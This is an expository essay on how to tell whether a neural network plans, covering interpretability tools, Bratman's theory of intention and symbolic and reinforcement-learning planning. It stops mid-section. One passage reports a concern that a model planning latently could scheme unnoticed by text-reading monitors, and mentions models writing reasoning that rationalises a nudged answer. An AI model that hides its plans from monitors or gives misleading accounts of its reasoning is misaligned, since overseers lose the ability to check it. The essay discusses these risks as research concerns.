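# Criteria for saying that a neural network plans

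## What is being asked when we ask whether a network plans

Planning is reasoning about which actions to take, and in what order, to reach a goal. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) starts from roughly this definition, which few people would dispute. Researchers have reported planning in two main kinds of artificial neural network: language models, which write text, and networks that play games such as chess. Others have examined similar networks and found none. Some of this disagreement is about the networks, but much of it is about the word "planning", because researchers who use it do not all test for the same thing.

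The standard example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The second line has to rhyme and make sense, and a writer might manage both through what Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, call planning or improvisation. A planner settles on "rabbit" before writing "His", and chooses the comparison with a starving animal because it leads to that word. An improviser chooses each step without using any representation of a later one, so it gets as far as "like a starving" before it finds that a rhyme is due and looks for one.

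### Why the finished line does not settle it

Planning and improvising can both produce the same seven words, so the neatness of the line doesn't show that the writer planned it. "Starving" prepares "rabbit" well, but an improviser also has the carrot and the hunger to work from, and after "like a starving", "rabbit" is the obvious word to rhyme with "grab it". A missed rhyme doesn't settle the question either, because the writer may have had no plan or a plan that went wrong.

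Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, describes the same difficulty at a road junction. An onlooker who sees a traveller turn left can't tell from the turn alone whether the traveller compared the two roads, repeated a habit, or followed some local rule. The problem is worse for neural networks because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, two networks can produce the same output for every input while computing it in radically different ways. A large set of couplets written under varied conditions would be better evidence than one line.

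Training a language model to predict the next word does not mean that it must improvise, although this is a popular argument. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. A network that has already computed "rabbit" may well predict "like" and "starving" better than one that has not, so training on the next word could itself reward looking further ahead. Nor can we conclude that models plan because people plan the words they are about to speak. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, think it plausible that language models have similar mechanisms, but confirming this requires examining the models' internal computations.

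### How a language model gets from one word to the next

A language model reads and produces text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The division can look odd. For example, one widely used model needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). One run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A surrounding program picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The second line of the couplet therefore takes at least seven passes.

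Within a pass, each token starts as a long list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. The numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are its activations there. Each layer has two components. One processes each position separately. The other, called attention, lets each position draw on information from itself and earlier positions in the text, but not later ones.

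Attention passes information only from earlier positions to later ones, which makes planning possible in a system that emits one token at a time. At the line break after "grab it", for example, the network has to produce the first word of the new line, but the activations there can also carry information about later words. If they carry "rabbit", every later position can pick it up through attention. Adding words to the text doesn't change the activations at the line break, so whatever the network worked out there is available again on each later pass. The network has no other memory between passes, and each pass works only from the trained weights and the text so far.

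A definition of planning that fits a game-playing network may not fit a language model well, because their outputs have different effects. A game-playing network takes in a board and outputs a move, and the rules and the opponent then determine the next board. Looking ahead in chess means representing what would follow from a move, whereas a word that a language model outputs is simply added to the text. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) nevertheless cites work on chess and Othello networks, including evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network, as the precedent for the search for plans in language models.

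### Reading activations and changing them

Raw activations are hard to interpret, partly because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, to re-express the activations as a combination of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. A direction that stands for one recognisable concept is called a feature. For example, one feature might stand for the word "rabbit" and another for words that rhyme with "it". Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, so the name can be wrong, and the auxiliary network only approximates the original. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features and still got satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

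A probe is a simpler tool, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. To probe for planning in couplets, a researcher records the activations at the line break in a few hundred couplets, trains the classifier to predict the last word of the second line, and tests it on couplets not used in training. A flexible enough classifier can succeed by memorising, so careful researchers train a second one on randomly assigned labels. The first probe's accuracy means little unless it is well above the second's.

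Features and probes are ways of looking. The other tools interfere. Ablation sets an activation or a feature to zero, or to its average value, and the researcher watches what breaks. Steering adds or subtracts a direction. If h stands for the activations at one layer and position, v for the direction and α for the strength, the network carries on from

h′ = h + αv

in place of h. To get v for a change of rhyme, Maar and colleagues average the activations over many first lines that rhyme with "pain", average them again over lines that rhyme with "sick", and take the difference. They add it at a single token and let the model write the second line as usual.

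Activation patching replaces an activation with the one from a different run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with landmarks. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites the activations at one place with the saved ones. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that place carries information that separates the two prompts. Patching is more precise than ablation, which removes all the information at that place, because patching preserves what the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Copying from a run that shows some behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying the other way tests whether it is necessary, and the two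 results can differ.

For the couplet, the analogous experiment copies the activations at the line break from a poem whose first line ends in "fright" into the poem about the carrot. Then one waits to see whether the new line ends in "night". (Experiments of this type have given different answers for different models.)

### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Hanna and Ameisen give the deliberately trivial example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could decode many of its future tokens, but no one would say the model plans. The same problem can arise with couplets. The activations at the line break may contain the rhyme only because attention copied it from "grab it", while every later position attends to "grab it" directly and doesn't use the copy. Ma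 and Rui raise this possibility as an objection to their own probing results.

Information can be easiest to decode where it has no effect on a network's output, and hard to decode where it does have an effect. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compared probing with patching, layer by layer, in an image network trained to count black shapes on a grid. In the middle layers, a probe could recover the count from the shapes' activations only weakly. Yet copying one shape's activations from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the network's answer from one to two. In the final layers, the probe recovered the count from the same places with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching there did not change the answer. The network is small, the task is artificial, and counting is not planning, but the experiment demonstrates the distinction clearly.

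Negative results need as much care as positive ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe's failure is poor evidence that the information is absent, since the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or too simple a classifier. An ablation that has no effect is also inconclusive, because networks often contain backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda mention a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost contribution.

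Interventions that have an effect are the best evidence available, but they can be too crude. Subtracting a direction strongly enough makes the model write gibberish, so "rabbit" disappears along with everything else. A successful injection shows that later steps respond to a representation the experimenter put there, but it leaves open whether the network would have formed one unaided.

### From a definition to a test

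Two people leave a supermarket with the same eggs, flour and butter. One brought a list, and the other wandered the aisles and picked up whatever looked good. Only the first planned the shopping. Planning is easy to define here as deciding what to buy before going to get it.

That definition is good, but it isn't enough to determine whether a stranger at the till planned their shopping, because it specifies neither what to observe nor which observation would count. The contents of the basket don't help. A list in the stranger's pocket would suggest a plan, but people write lists and then never look at them, so information can be present without being used. The definition also leaves open whether a regular who buys the same things every Friday, without a list or a decision, has planned, and whether someone who came in wanting "something for a cake" has.

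Suppose instead that an experimenter swaps the list at the door for one with fish in place of flour, and follows the shopper. The shopper counts as planning only if they skip the baking aisle and walk to the fish counter. This is an operational criterion, meaning a test with a stated procedure and a stated result that counts as passing. A shopper who has memorized the list fails this test, although most people would say that this shopper planned too. Whoever proposes the test has to defend or repair that exclusion, but the stated procedure at least lets everyone see it.

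Nainani and colleagues propose a criterion for planning in language models. Their test is to find a feature that is active early and promotes a word that appears only later, subtract it at the early position, and let the model continue from there. The model counts as planning if the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later word changes, and the later word itself disappears. If the output becomes nonsense, the test is inconclusive. Someone who thinks that fixing the later word early is enough for planning, whatever happens to the words in between, will reject the requirement that a token on the way to it must change.

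The word "planning" can also be defined by a weak test or a strict one. Ma and Rui call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can read the coming rhyme there substantially better than at other positions. They reserve the term "causally active planning site" for a place where patching substantially redirects the rhyme. A model can meet the weaker standard and fail the stricter one, so two researchers who used different standards could agree on every measurement and still report opposite findings about the same network.

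### Plans in the activations and plans on the page

Latent planning takes place in a model's activations and is not written in its output. A written plan is text that the model produces and can later read, including the visible reasoning that many models produce before they answer. For example, a model asked for a couplet might first write a note that a line should end on "rabbit", and then compose that line. Maar and colleagues call latent planning implicit and written planning explicit.

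A written plan clearly exists, but it may be very unclear whether it governs what follows. Maar and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer and the models then wrote out reasoning that rationalised it. The answer seems to have shaped the reasoning, which looks like latent planning underneath a written justification. Hanna and Ameisen see a safety problem in latent planning, since a model that plans without writing anything down could scheme unnoticed by monitors who rely on its text.

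### Four views of planning

The competing criteria reflect different ideas of what planning is. In the philosophy of action, a plan is a commitment. Unless there is reason to reconsider, a writer of the couplet who has settled on "rabbit" sticks to it and rules out other lines because of it. In symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, planning is a search, in which the writer would generate several possible lines, work out where each leads, evaluate them and choose one. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of networks, look for an early representation of "rabbit" that causes the word to appear later. Researchers who study behaviour look for a pattern across many cases, regardless of what happens inside the network. For example, they might check whether the lines still end in a fitting rhyme when someone changes the circumstances.

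## Planning as commitment: the philosophy of action

The idea that a plan is a commitment comes mainly from Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Philosophers had usually explained intention in terms of belief and desire. If someone raises her arm because she wants a cab and believes that raising it will bring one, her intention on this account is just that desire and belief and how they relate to her action. Bratman began instead with intentions about the future, where the account seems weaker.

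Suppose a traveller wants to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday and believes she can, but would also like to stay another day. She may still be undecided. Once she decides to fly, she starts looking into how to get to the airport and turns down a dinner on Sunday night, even if she wants to stay as much as before. It is normal to want two incompatible things, but a mistake to intend them both. Believing that she will do something isn't enough for intending it either, since she could be certain that she will oversleep on Sunday without intending to.

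A defender of the older account could reply that deciding simply gives her a new belief, that she will fly on Sunday. Bratman's approach doesn't depend on refuting this reply. He drops the assumption that intention must reduce to something else and describes what intentions do in an agent's thinking and action. This helps anyone examining a neural network, because an experiment can look for a state with the same functions.

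### A flight home on Sunday

Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), describes a trip of this kind. He intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The plan is partial, because he hasn't yet decided when to leave the hotel or how to get to the airport, and will fill in these details later. It is also hierarchical, because "take a cab" will go under "get to the airport", which goes under "fly home".

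An incomplete plan leaves the problem of how to carry it out. Bratman doesn't have to decide how to reach the airport straight away, but he has to decide in time, or he will have an end and no way of achieving it. He could take an afternoon limousine, but he has also planned to meet an old friend then. His plans must be consistent with each other and with what he believes, so he rules out the limousine without weighing its comfort against the friend's company. That leaves a cab and a bus, which he compares for speed, convenience and cost.

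The more of a plan an agent has filled in, the more options it rules out. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) describe someone who plans to buy a book and then considers spending all her cash at lunch. Her plan rules out the lunch if she has decided to pay for the book in cash, but may allow it if she has only decided to buy the book, because she can pay for the book by card.

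At six o'clock on Sunday, the intention controls what Bratman does, and he at least tries to get a cab. Until then he can revoke the intention, but by default he leaves it alone and doesn't reconsider flying every time the city looks pleasant.

### Why settle anything in advance?

An agent with unlimited powers of thought could manage without plans, because it could work out the best available action at every moment. Bratman and colleagues point out that real agents take time to compute and that the world changes while they do, so a long deliberation can end with its assumptions out of date. A plan shortens deliberation by narrowing it to a definite question and ruling out many possible answers. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) describes intentions as a store for the results of deliberation, without which a decision today would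 have no connection with what the agent does next week.

Plans also help with coordination. Bratman's spouse can arrange to meet his plane only if he is likely to be on it, and he can make appointments for Monday only if he can count on being back.

A language model has a similar limit. Each forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so the model can't spend longer on a hard word. Choosing how a couplet ends at the line break would leave later passes more computation for grammar and sense.

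Donald Davidson, whom Bratman quotes, compared an intention to an interim report on what seems desirable given what the agent now knows. If her view changes, she has no further reason to follow the report. Bratman replies that changing one's mind has disadvantages of its own. Suppose a woman has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, and on the way she learns that there is also a string quartet. Let B be how much she would gain by switching, and C how much she would lose by reconsidering, including the effort of rethinking her other arrangements. If B is greater than C, she should reconsider. If B is positive but smaller than C, she would change her mind if she reconsidered, but she does better not to reconsider. She can then reasonably act on an intention that she would reasonably have abandoned on reflection.

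She can't find out B without doing much of the thinking counted in C, so Bratman appeals to habit. People seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider, and their habits of reconsidering are reasonable if those habits serve their desires well enough over the long run. But if she learns that the theatre has burned down, she must reconsider whatever her habits are, because she can't rationally intend what she believes to be impossible. She doesn't need to reconsider if she learns that the play has just won a prize, since that only gives her another reason to go.

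### Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal

Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque published a formal version of the theory in 1990. They define intention as "choice with commitment", in the phrase that *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) takes from them. The commitment comes from what they call a persistent goal. Let p be the outcome, such as the traveller being home. BEL(p) means that the agent believes p, and GOAL(p) means that p holds in all the futures the agent has chosen to aim at. LATER(p) means that p is false now but will be true at some time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. Then

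P-GOAL(p) = BEL(¬p) ∧ GOAL(LATER(p)) ∧ BEFORE(BEL(p) ∨ BEL(□¬p), ¬GOAL(LATER(p)))

An agent has a persistent goal p if she believes that p is not yet true, aims for it to become true, and will not give up that aim until she believes either that p is true or that it never will be. She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of doing it and of believing, just beforehand, that she is about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, such as dozing off on the wrong bus and waking up at the airport.

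One objection is that this describes a fanatic. Suppose the traveller is flying home only to see her sister, and on Saturday the sister turns up at the hotel. The traveller isn't home yet and could still get there, so neither condition for dropping the goal holds, and she has to fly. Cohen and Levesque offer a second version, in which the goal depends on a reason q and the agent may also drop the goal if it comes to believe q is false. This lets the traveller drop her goal only if q already covers whatever might go wrong with her reasons. The second version also leaves out the time and effort that reconsidering takes, which was Bratman's explanation of why plans should be stable.

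Side effects cause a different problem. Bratman distinguished what people intend from what they merely expect to result, and Cohen and Levesque wanted their definition to preserve this distinction. It often does. A traveller who expects a headache on the plane needn't have it as a persistent goal, because if she stops expecting the headache, she can stop aiming at futures that contain it. But suppose she is certain throughout that the dog will bark if and only if she comes home on Sunday. Every future she aims at then contains the barking, and she can't stop aiming at it without giving up the trip. The barking is therefore also a persistent goal under the definition, although she doesn't intend to make the dog bark.

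The definition also doesn't require any reasoning about means. The traveller could satisfy it while sitting in her hotel room until the last flight had left, without thinking about how to get to the airport. It captures a plan's resistance to reconsideration much better than the way a plan prompts further planning.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Bratman and colleagues had already sketched a design for an artificial agent that gives each of these jobs to a separate component. If the agent has decided to read a certain book today, a means-end reasoner proposes going to the library or the bookshop. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent's surroundings change. A compatibility filter discards options that conflict with existing plans, and a deliberation process weighs those that remain. An override runs alongside the filter and sets the conditions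 under which the agent weighs a conflicting option against its plan instead of discarding it.

It is difficult to decide how sensitive the override should be. If it is too sensitive, the agent reconsiders constantly and its plans save it no work, but an agent with an insensitive override will keep heading to the library even when it sees smoke. The filter also has to take less computation than the deliberation it saves. The designers were willing to accept a rough filter that sometimes lets a conflicting option through or blocks a compatible one.

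Researchers call this a belief-desire-intention architecture. *Agents and Philosophy* traces it directly to Bratman's book and credits Rao and Georgeff with formalising it in 1995. Such a program typically runs a loop in which it updates its beliefs, picks a suitable recipe from a library its programmers wrote, adds the recipe to its current intentions and carries out a step. A recipe can contain a step such as "get to the airport", which the program fills in with another recipe when it reaches that step. The Procedural Reasoning System, an early example, acted on partial plans of this sort.

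Such a program stores its intentions, in the programmer's sense of the word, in a labelled list, so anyone reading the list can see whether the program has a given intention. Because a trained network has no such list, a researcher who suspects that a pattern of activations or a passage of the model's text is a plan has to find out whether it functions as one.

### Four tests for commitment

Suppose a language model is arranging the Sunday trip, and a researcher has found what may be its plan, either in the activations or in a written list of steps. Bratman's account suggests four tests.

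| Test | What the researcher does | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Replaces the candidate plan with a different one and leaves everything else alone | The model acts on the substituted plan when the time comes, in varied circumstances |
| Means | Leaves a necessary step open, and runs the model with and without the candidate plan | The model works out the missing step in time when the plan is present, and not when it is absent |
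| Screening | Offers an attractive option that conflicts with the plan, with and without the plan present | The model takes the option without the plan and discards it with the plan, even if the option improves a little |
| Stability | Changes the circumstances after the model has settled on the plan | The plan survives irrelevant changes, and the model drops or revises it when it has succeeded or become impossible |

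Control is necessary but far from sufficient, since a reflex also involves a state that causes an action. The requirement of varied circumstances comes from Ward (2026), who argues that representations that direct action help explain how a system reaches a particular outcome when conditions inside or outside it vary. If the model tries the bus after the cab fails to come, the plan does more than trigger a fixed response.

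The screening test includes small improvements to the option because a model might weigh the limousine and reject it as slightly worse. Making the limousine a little cheaper should then sometimes change the model's choice. A model that filters out options before weighing them won't respond to small changes, although a large one may trigger an override.

The most informative test of stability compares a model that has already settled on a plan with a fresh model given the same facts but no plan. Suppose the plan includes a flight, and then a slightly better one appears. If the fresh model picks the new flight and the settled model keeps the old one, the earlier decision has made the kind of difference Bratman describes. But if the settled model also kept the old flight after the airline cancelled it, its commitment would be too rigid.

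*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a related test of whether a model intended an outcome. For example, a user reports a heart attack, and the model tells them to call an ambulance. The user then adds that an ambulance is already on its way. If the model changes its advice, that counts as evidence that it intended to get an ambulance called. This checks one of Cohen and Levesque's conditions, that an agent may drop a goal it believes it has achieved. But a model with no lasting goal could pass by responding sensibly to each new message, so the result needs support from the other tests.

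Finding an "intention" direction in the activations may not be enough to replace the four tests. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that mapping internal states onto beliefs, desires and intentions is too fragile, and that interpretability needs grounding in behaviour. The four tests rely on behaviour, but they also intervene on a specific state, which makes it harder to attribute the behaviour to the wrong state.

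### Williams on function vectors and "rabbit"

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, compares the insides of language models with human intentions in a paper called *Intention-like representations in language models?* The abstract, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, reports a mixed result. Models have representations that resemble intentions in many respects but differ from them in important ways. Williams explains the reasoning in an interview, AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*

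Williams looks for five marks of intention. Unlike a belief, which describes the world, an intention directs action. It can concern the near or distant future, and it can be detailed or abstract. It involves commitment, and it contributes to planning by prompting a search for means and constraining other intentions. Williams draws heavily on Bratman for commitment and planning, and he treats all five marks as typical features rather than a definition.

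One of his candidates is the function vector, which Eric Todd and colleagues identified in language models. Given pairs such as "rich, poor" and "young, old" and then the word "up", a model answers "down". The researchers extracted a direction that seemed to carry the task of finding an opposite. When they added it while a model processed the word "common" with no examples, the model produced "rare". The direction clearly influences action, and it is abstract, since it works for many words. But the researchers didn't test how one such representation affects another, so their experiments provide little evidence about planning.

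The other candidate is the "rabbit" feature that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku before the model began the second line of the couplet. It meets the planning criterion better, because it affects the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. Williams thinks the features may even be related as end and means, since a feature for rhyming with "it" activates "rabbit" and other possible rhymes. "Rabbit" is perhaps better described as one way of filling in an abstract aim than as a means to it, but Bratman's partial plans also need to be filled in this way.

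It is less clear that the feature directs action. A model produces no text while it processes a prompt, so a "rabbit" representation that is active then might be a prediction about the poem rather than a decision about how to write it. Some philosophers think a state has the function of directing action only if it was selected for doing so, which makes the network's training relevant. Pretraining rewards a network for predicting text that someone else wrote. Later training may reward the text the network generates, which could select for states that direct writing. Williams concludes that the answer might differ from one model to another.

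Both candidates do worst on commitment. At the end of the first line, features for "rabbit", "habit" and "grab it" are active together, and Williams says they all seem to influence what follows. A person who intended to spend the same week in Denmark and in Thailand would be making a mistake, but the network apparently keeps incompatible endings active without difficulty. Williams also notes that a program picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt could end in "rabbit" on most runs and "habit" on others.

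The parallel activation is a serious point, but the random choice of tokens isn't. A person might choose Denmark one year and Thailand the next and be committed each time. Commitment depends on whether the model, within a single run, holds to an ending once it has started towards it. Always picking the most likely token would make every run identical without changing the activations at the line break, so it can't be what gives a model commitment. Even the parallel activation might be a stage of deliberation. If "habit" stopped having any effect a few words into the line, the model could have settled on "rabbit" by then, though not at the line break. Williams allows that further research might find a representation that settles the matter, but suspects that these networks generally work by biasing the output one way or another, because that is good enough for the task.

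### Goldstein and Levinstein on agents that write plans

Millière and Buckner's survey *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concluded that language models probably lack the sustained, hierarchical intentions that support long-term planning. It compared them with a professor whose general aim of teaching includes many smaller ones, such as explaining an objection to utilitarianism. Coding agents now make that judgment look dated. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein describe language models that break a programming task into subgoals, work across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. Such an agent often writes a list of steps and then follows it, which looks much like filling in a partial plan.

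Goldstein and Levinstein nevertheless leave open whether language models have intentions. They observe that users set the agents' goals, that each session begins without memory of earlier ones, and that an agent's behaviour may come from several influences (its original training, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's) with no clear order among them. Who set the goal doesn't matter much for the narrower question of commitment, since an employee who books a trip for her manager still has a plan. The lack of memory limits how far ahead an agent can plan, but it can still plan within a session. The mix of influences is more worrying, because an agent with conflicting dispositions may not screen out options that conflict with its plan at all.

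They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. A slight change in the wording of a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing a single goal by various means. In reply, they suggest that each session might involve a separate agent with its own aims, such as winning at chess or writing a poem. Alternatively, the varied outputs might all serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

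Either reply could be right, but a change of wording at the start of a session affects which plan the model forms, so it doesn't test Bratman's kind of stability. Two travellers may choose different flights because a travel agent described the flights differently to each of them, and each may then keep to their choice. To test commitment, the researcher has to let the model settle on a plan before changing the wording, as in the experiments on whether a model's plan persists. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on whether models form plans that remain coherent when prompting conditions vary.

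### Do these standards exclude animals and children?

A cat stalking a bird doesn't check its intentions for consistency, and a three-year-old going upstairs for a toy bear has no view about next summer. If Bratman's standards imply that neither of them plans, the standards may describe only how organised adults plan. Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers similarly reject demanding theories of reasoning because they exclude unconscious reasoning and much of what animals do. Some theories of mind are far more permissive. Interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett hold that having beliefs and intentions is only a matter of whether they explain one's behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) that, on this view, very simple creatures can have beliefs and intentions.

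Part of the reply is that Bratman set out to describe agents like us, with limited resources and a strong need for coordination. A creature can pursue a goal without being a planner in his sense. The tests are also less demanding than the objection supposes. None of them requires language or thought about one's own intentions, and Bratman himself attributes most reconsideration to habit. The cat may ignore a leaf that blows past, go round the bush when the direct route is blocked, and give up when the bird flies off. If the child finds the bedroom door shut, she may shout for someone to open it and then refuse a biscuit until she has the bear. These plans are short and have few levels, but they show evidence of means, screening and stability.

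Lowering the standard much further would admit systems as simple as a thermostat. A thermostat has a state that controls the heating, survives irrelevant changes and switches the boiler off when the room is warm enough. But if the boiler fails, the thermostat can't find another way to heat the room, and it has no other options to screen out. A network that passes only the tests of control and stability therefore shouldn't count as planning in Bratman's sense, but one that passes all four tests over a few lines of text has a reasonable claim to, even if it never plans further ahead.

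## Planning as search over actions: symbolic AI and reinforcement learning

Bratman focused more on what a plan does for an agent that already has one than on how the agent finds a plan that will work. AI researchers began with the second question. In symbolic AI, a program represents the world as explicit statements and reasons by manipulating them. Planning is then a search for a sequence of actions that would turn the present situation into the desired one.

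A classical planning problem has three parts: an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that hold at some moment, and the goal lists the facts that must hold at the end. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, introduced an influential way of describing the actions. STRIPS was a program for a robot that moved around and pushed boxes. Each action in it has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take the action, and two lists of effects. The add list contains the facts that the action makes true, and the delete list contains those that stop being true. In a simplified notation, an action a is possible in state s if s contains everything in pre(a), and it leads to the new state

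s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Anything on neither list stays as it was. By contrast, an earlier program by Cordell Green needed a separate axiom to establish that boxes stay put when the robot moves, and might have to prove it again after every step.

Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in an earlier note on the same program, distinguish applying an action to a description of the world from making the robot carry it out. During planning, the program only calculates what would happen, so it can work through a bad plan without the robot damaging anything.

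### Three blocks on a table

The standard example is Blocks World, in which a robot arm rearranges blocks on a table. The arm moves one block at a time, and can only move a block that has nothing on top of it. It can put the block on the table or on another block that has nothing on top. Suppose C is on A, and A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

The action "move C from A to the table" has two preconditions, that C is on A and that C is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it. Its add list contains "C is on the table" and "A is clear", and its delete list contains "C is on A". The other actions follow the same pattern.

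Three moves are possible at the start. The arm can put C on the table, C on B, or B on C. The last looks promising because it achieves half the goal at once. But the result is a tower with B on C and C on A, in which B is the only block the arm can move, and the only place to put it is back on the table. The program therefore rejects this branch. Putting C on B isn't hopeless, but C has to come off again, so it wastes a move. The remaining branch works:

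| Move | Resulting state | Moves now possible |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | C on A; A and B on the table | C to the table, C onto B, B onto C |
| C to the table | A, B and C on the table | Any block onto any other |
| B onto C | B on C; A and C on the table | A onto B, B onto A, B to the table |
| A onto B | A on B, B on C, C on the table | The program stops, because the goal holds |

The problem is small, but achieving either half of the goal as quickly as possible makes the other half harder to achieve. If the arm starts by putting B on C, it buries A. If it clears A and puts it on B straight away, A has to come off again before B can go onto C. To solve the problem, the program has to work out how the actions interfere with each other, as well as having a description of what each one does.

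Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so a program can try them all. This soon becomes impractical for larger problems. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues note in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, a review of how people plan, that K options at each of N steps give K^N sequences. Ten options at each of twenty steps give 10^20. STRIPS narrowed the search by comparing the current state with the goal, picking an action that would reduce the difference, and treating that action's preconditions as a new, smaller goal. For example, A must be clear before it can be moved onto B, so C must first move off it.

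A partial-order planner searches through incomplete plans rather than states, and puts two actions in order only when one would otherwise interfere with the other. In the example, all three moves have to happen in a fixed order. But if the goal also included putting block D on block E elsewhere on the table, the planner could leave open when to do that, much as Bratman left open how to get to the airport.

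### Sutton and Barto's broader definition

A fixed sequence of moves is of little use if blocks slip or someone else keeps moving them. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, therefore uses policies. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state the agent might be in. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a leading textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define planning as any computation that uses a model of the environment to produce or improve a policy. A model is anything the agent can use to predict the results of its actions.

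One of their simplest examples makes the role of the model clear. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate of the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. The agent picks a state and an action at random, asks its model for the next state s′ and the reward r, and adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, η sets the size of the adjustment, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An agent using this formula is planning if s′ and r come from a model, and learning by trial and error if they come from real experience.

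This definition is much broader than the one behind STRIPS, because the agent doesn't need a list of steps and can plan overnight for situations it may never meet. Kuperwajs and colleagues define planning more narrowly, as making a decision by mentally simulating the consequences of possible actions and choosing the action with the highest expected value. Improving a policy overnight without making a decision wouldn't count as planning under their definition, but both definitions require a model.

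### What "model-free" describes

An agent is model-based if it learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. A model-free agent learns directly which actions tend to bring rewards. Psychologists distinguish the two with the two-step task. In a simplified version, the left button usually opens a red room and occasionally a blue one, and the right button does the reverse. Suppose an agent presses left, gets the blue room, and finds money there. A simple model-free agent becomes more likely to press left again, because pressing left was just rewarded. A model-based agent presses right, because that button usually opens the blue room.

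People behave like a mixture of model-based and model-free learners. Kuperwajs and colleagues add that the experiment is less decisive than it looks, because some researchers argue that a more sophisticated model-free learner could also press right.

"Model-free" describes an agent's training, though it is easily mistaken for a description of the trained agent. In model-free training, the algorithm doesn't train the network to predict the next state, and only adjusts the weights so that rewarded actions become more likely. If predicting the consequences of moves helps to win rewards, training can favour a network that predicts them. Concluding from the training method that it can't have produced such a network would repeat the redescription fallacy.

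In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks in this way on puzzles such as Sokoban, without giving them a model or a structure designed for search. The networks behaved in many respects like planners. Researchers have to look inside such a network to find out whether it has learned a model of its own.

### Pengi and its penguin

In the 1980s some AI researchers began to doubt that competent action needs a plan. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) criticised the idea that a plan is a program written by an intelligent planner and followed exactly by a simple executive. They argued that such programs take too much computation to construct, soon become out of date when unpredictable events occur, and have to specify too much detail. The executive also still has to work out which object in front of it the plan refers to.

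Their alternative was Pengi, a system that plays a video game in which a penguin kills bees by kicking ice cubes at them. In one situation, no cube is in line with the bee, but the penguin can kick a cube so that it slides into a second cube and stops in line with the bee. A planner would write four steps: go to the cube, kick it, go round to its other side, and kick it at the bee. Pengi may well make the same four moves without having written any steps. A program carrying out that plan makes the final kick because it has reached step four, while Pengi makes it because a cube is now in line with a bee.

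Pengi does take the future into account, by recognising arrangements of cubes and bees that predict what will happen after a kick. Agre and Chapman stress that improvising can involve ideas about what comes next, so their "improvisation" is broader than what interpretability researchers contrast with planning. Agre and Chapman also complained that people used "planning" to mean little more than acting sensibly, when the word should at least imply that there is a plan.

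Agre and Chapman thought plans were useful in the way that directions from a friend are. Three people who didn't know the area walked from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway with one sentence of directions, which didn't mention a fence they had to go round or that one of the streets had no sign. If a language model uses its written plans this way, a researcher shouldn't expect it to follow every step literally, and a small departure from the plan doesn't show that the plan had no influence.

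### Working out every response in advance

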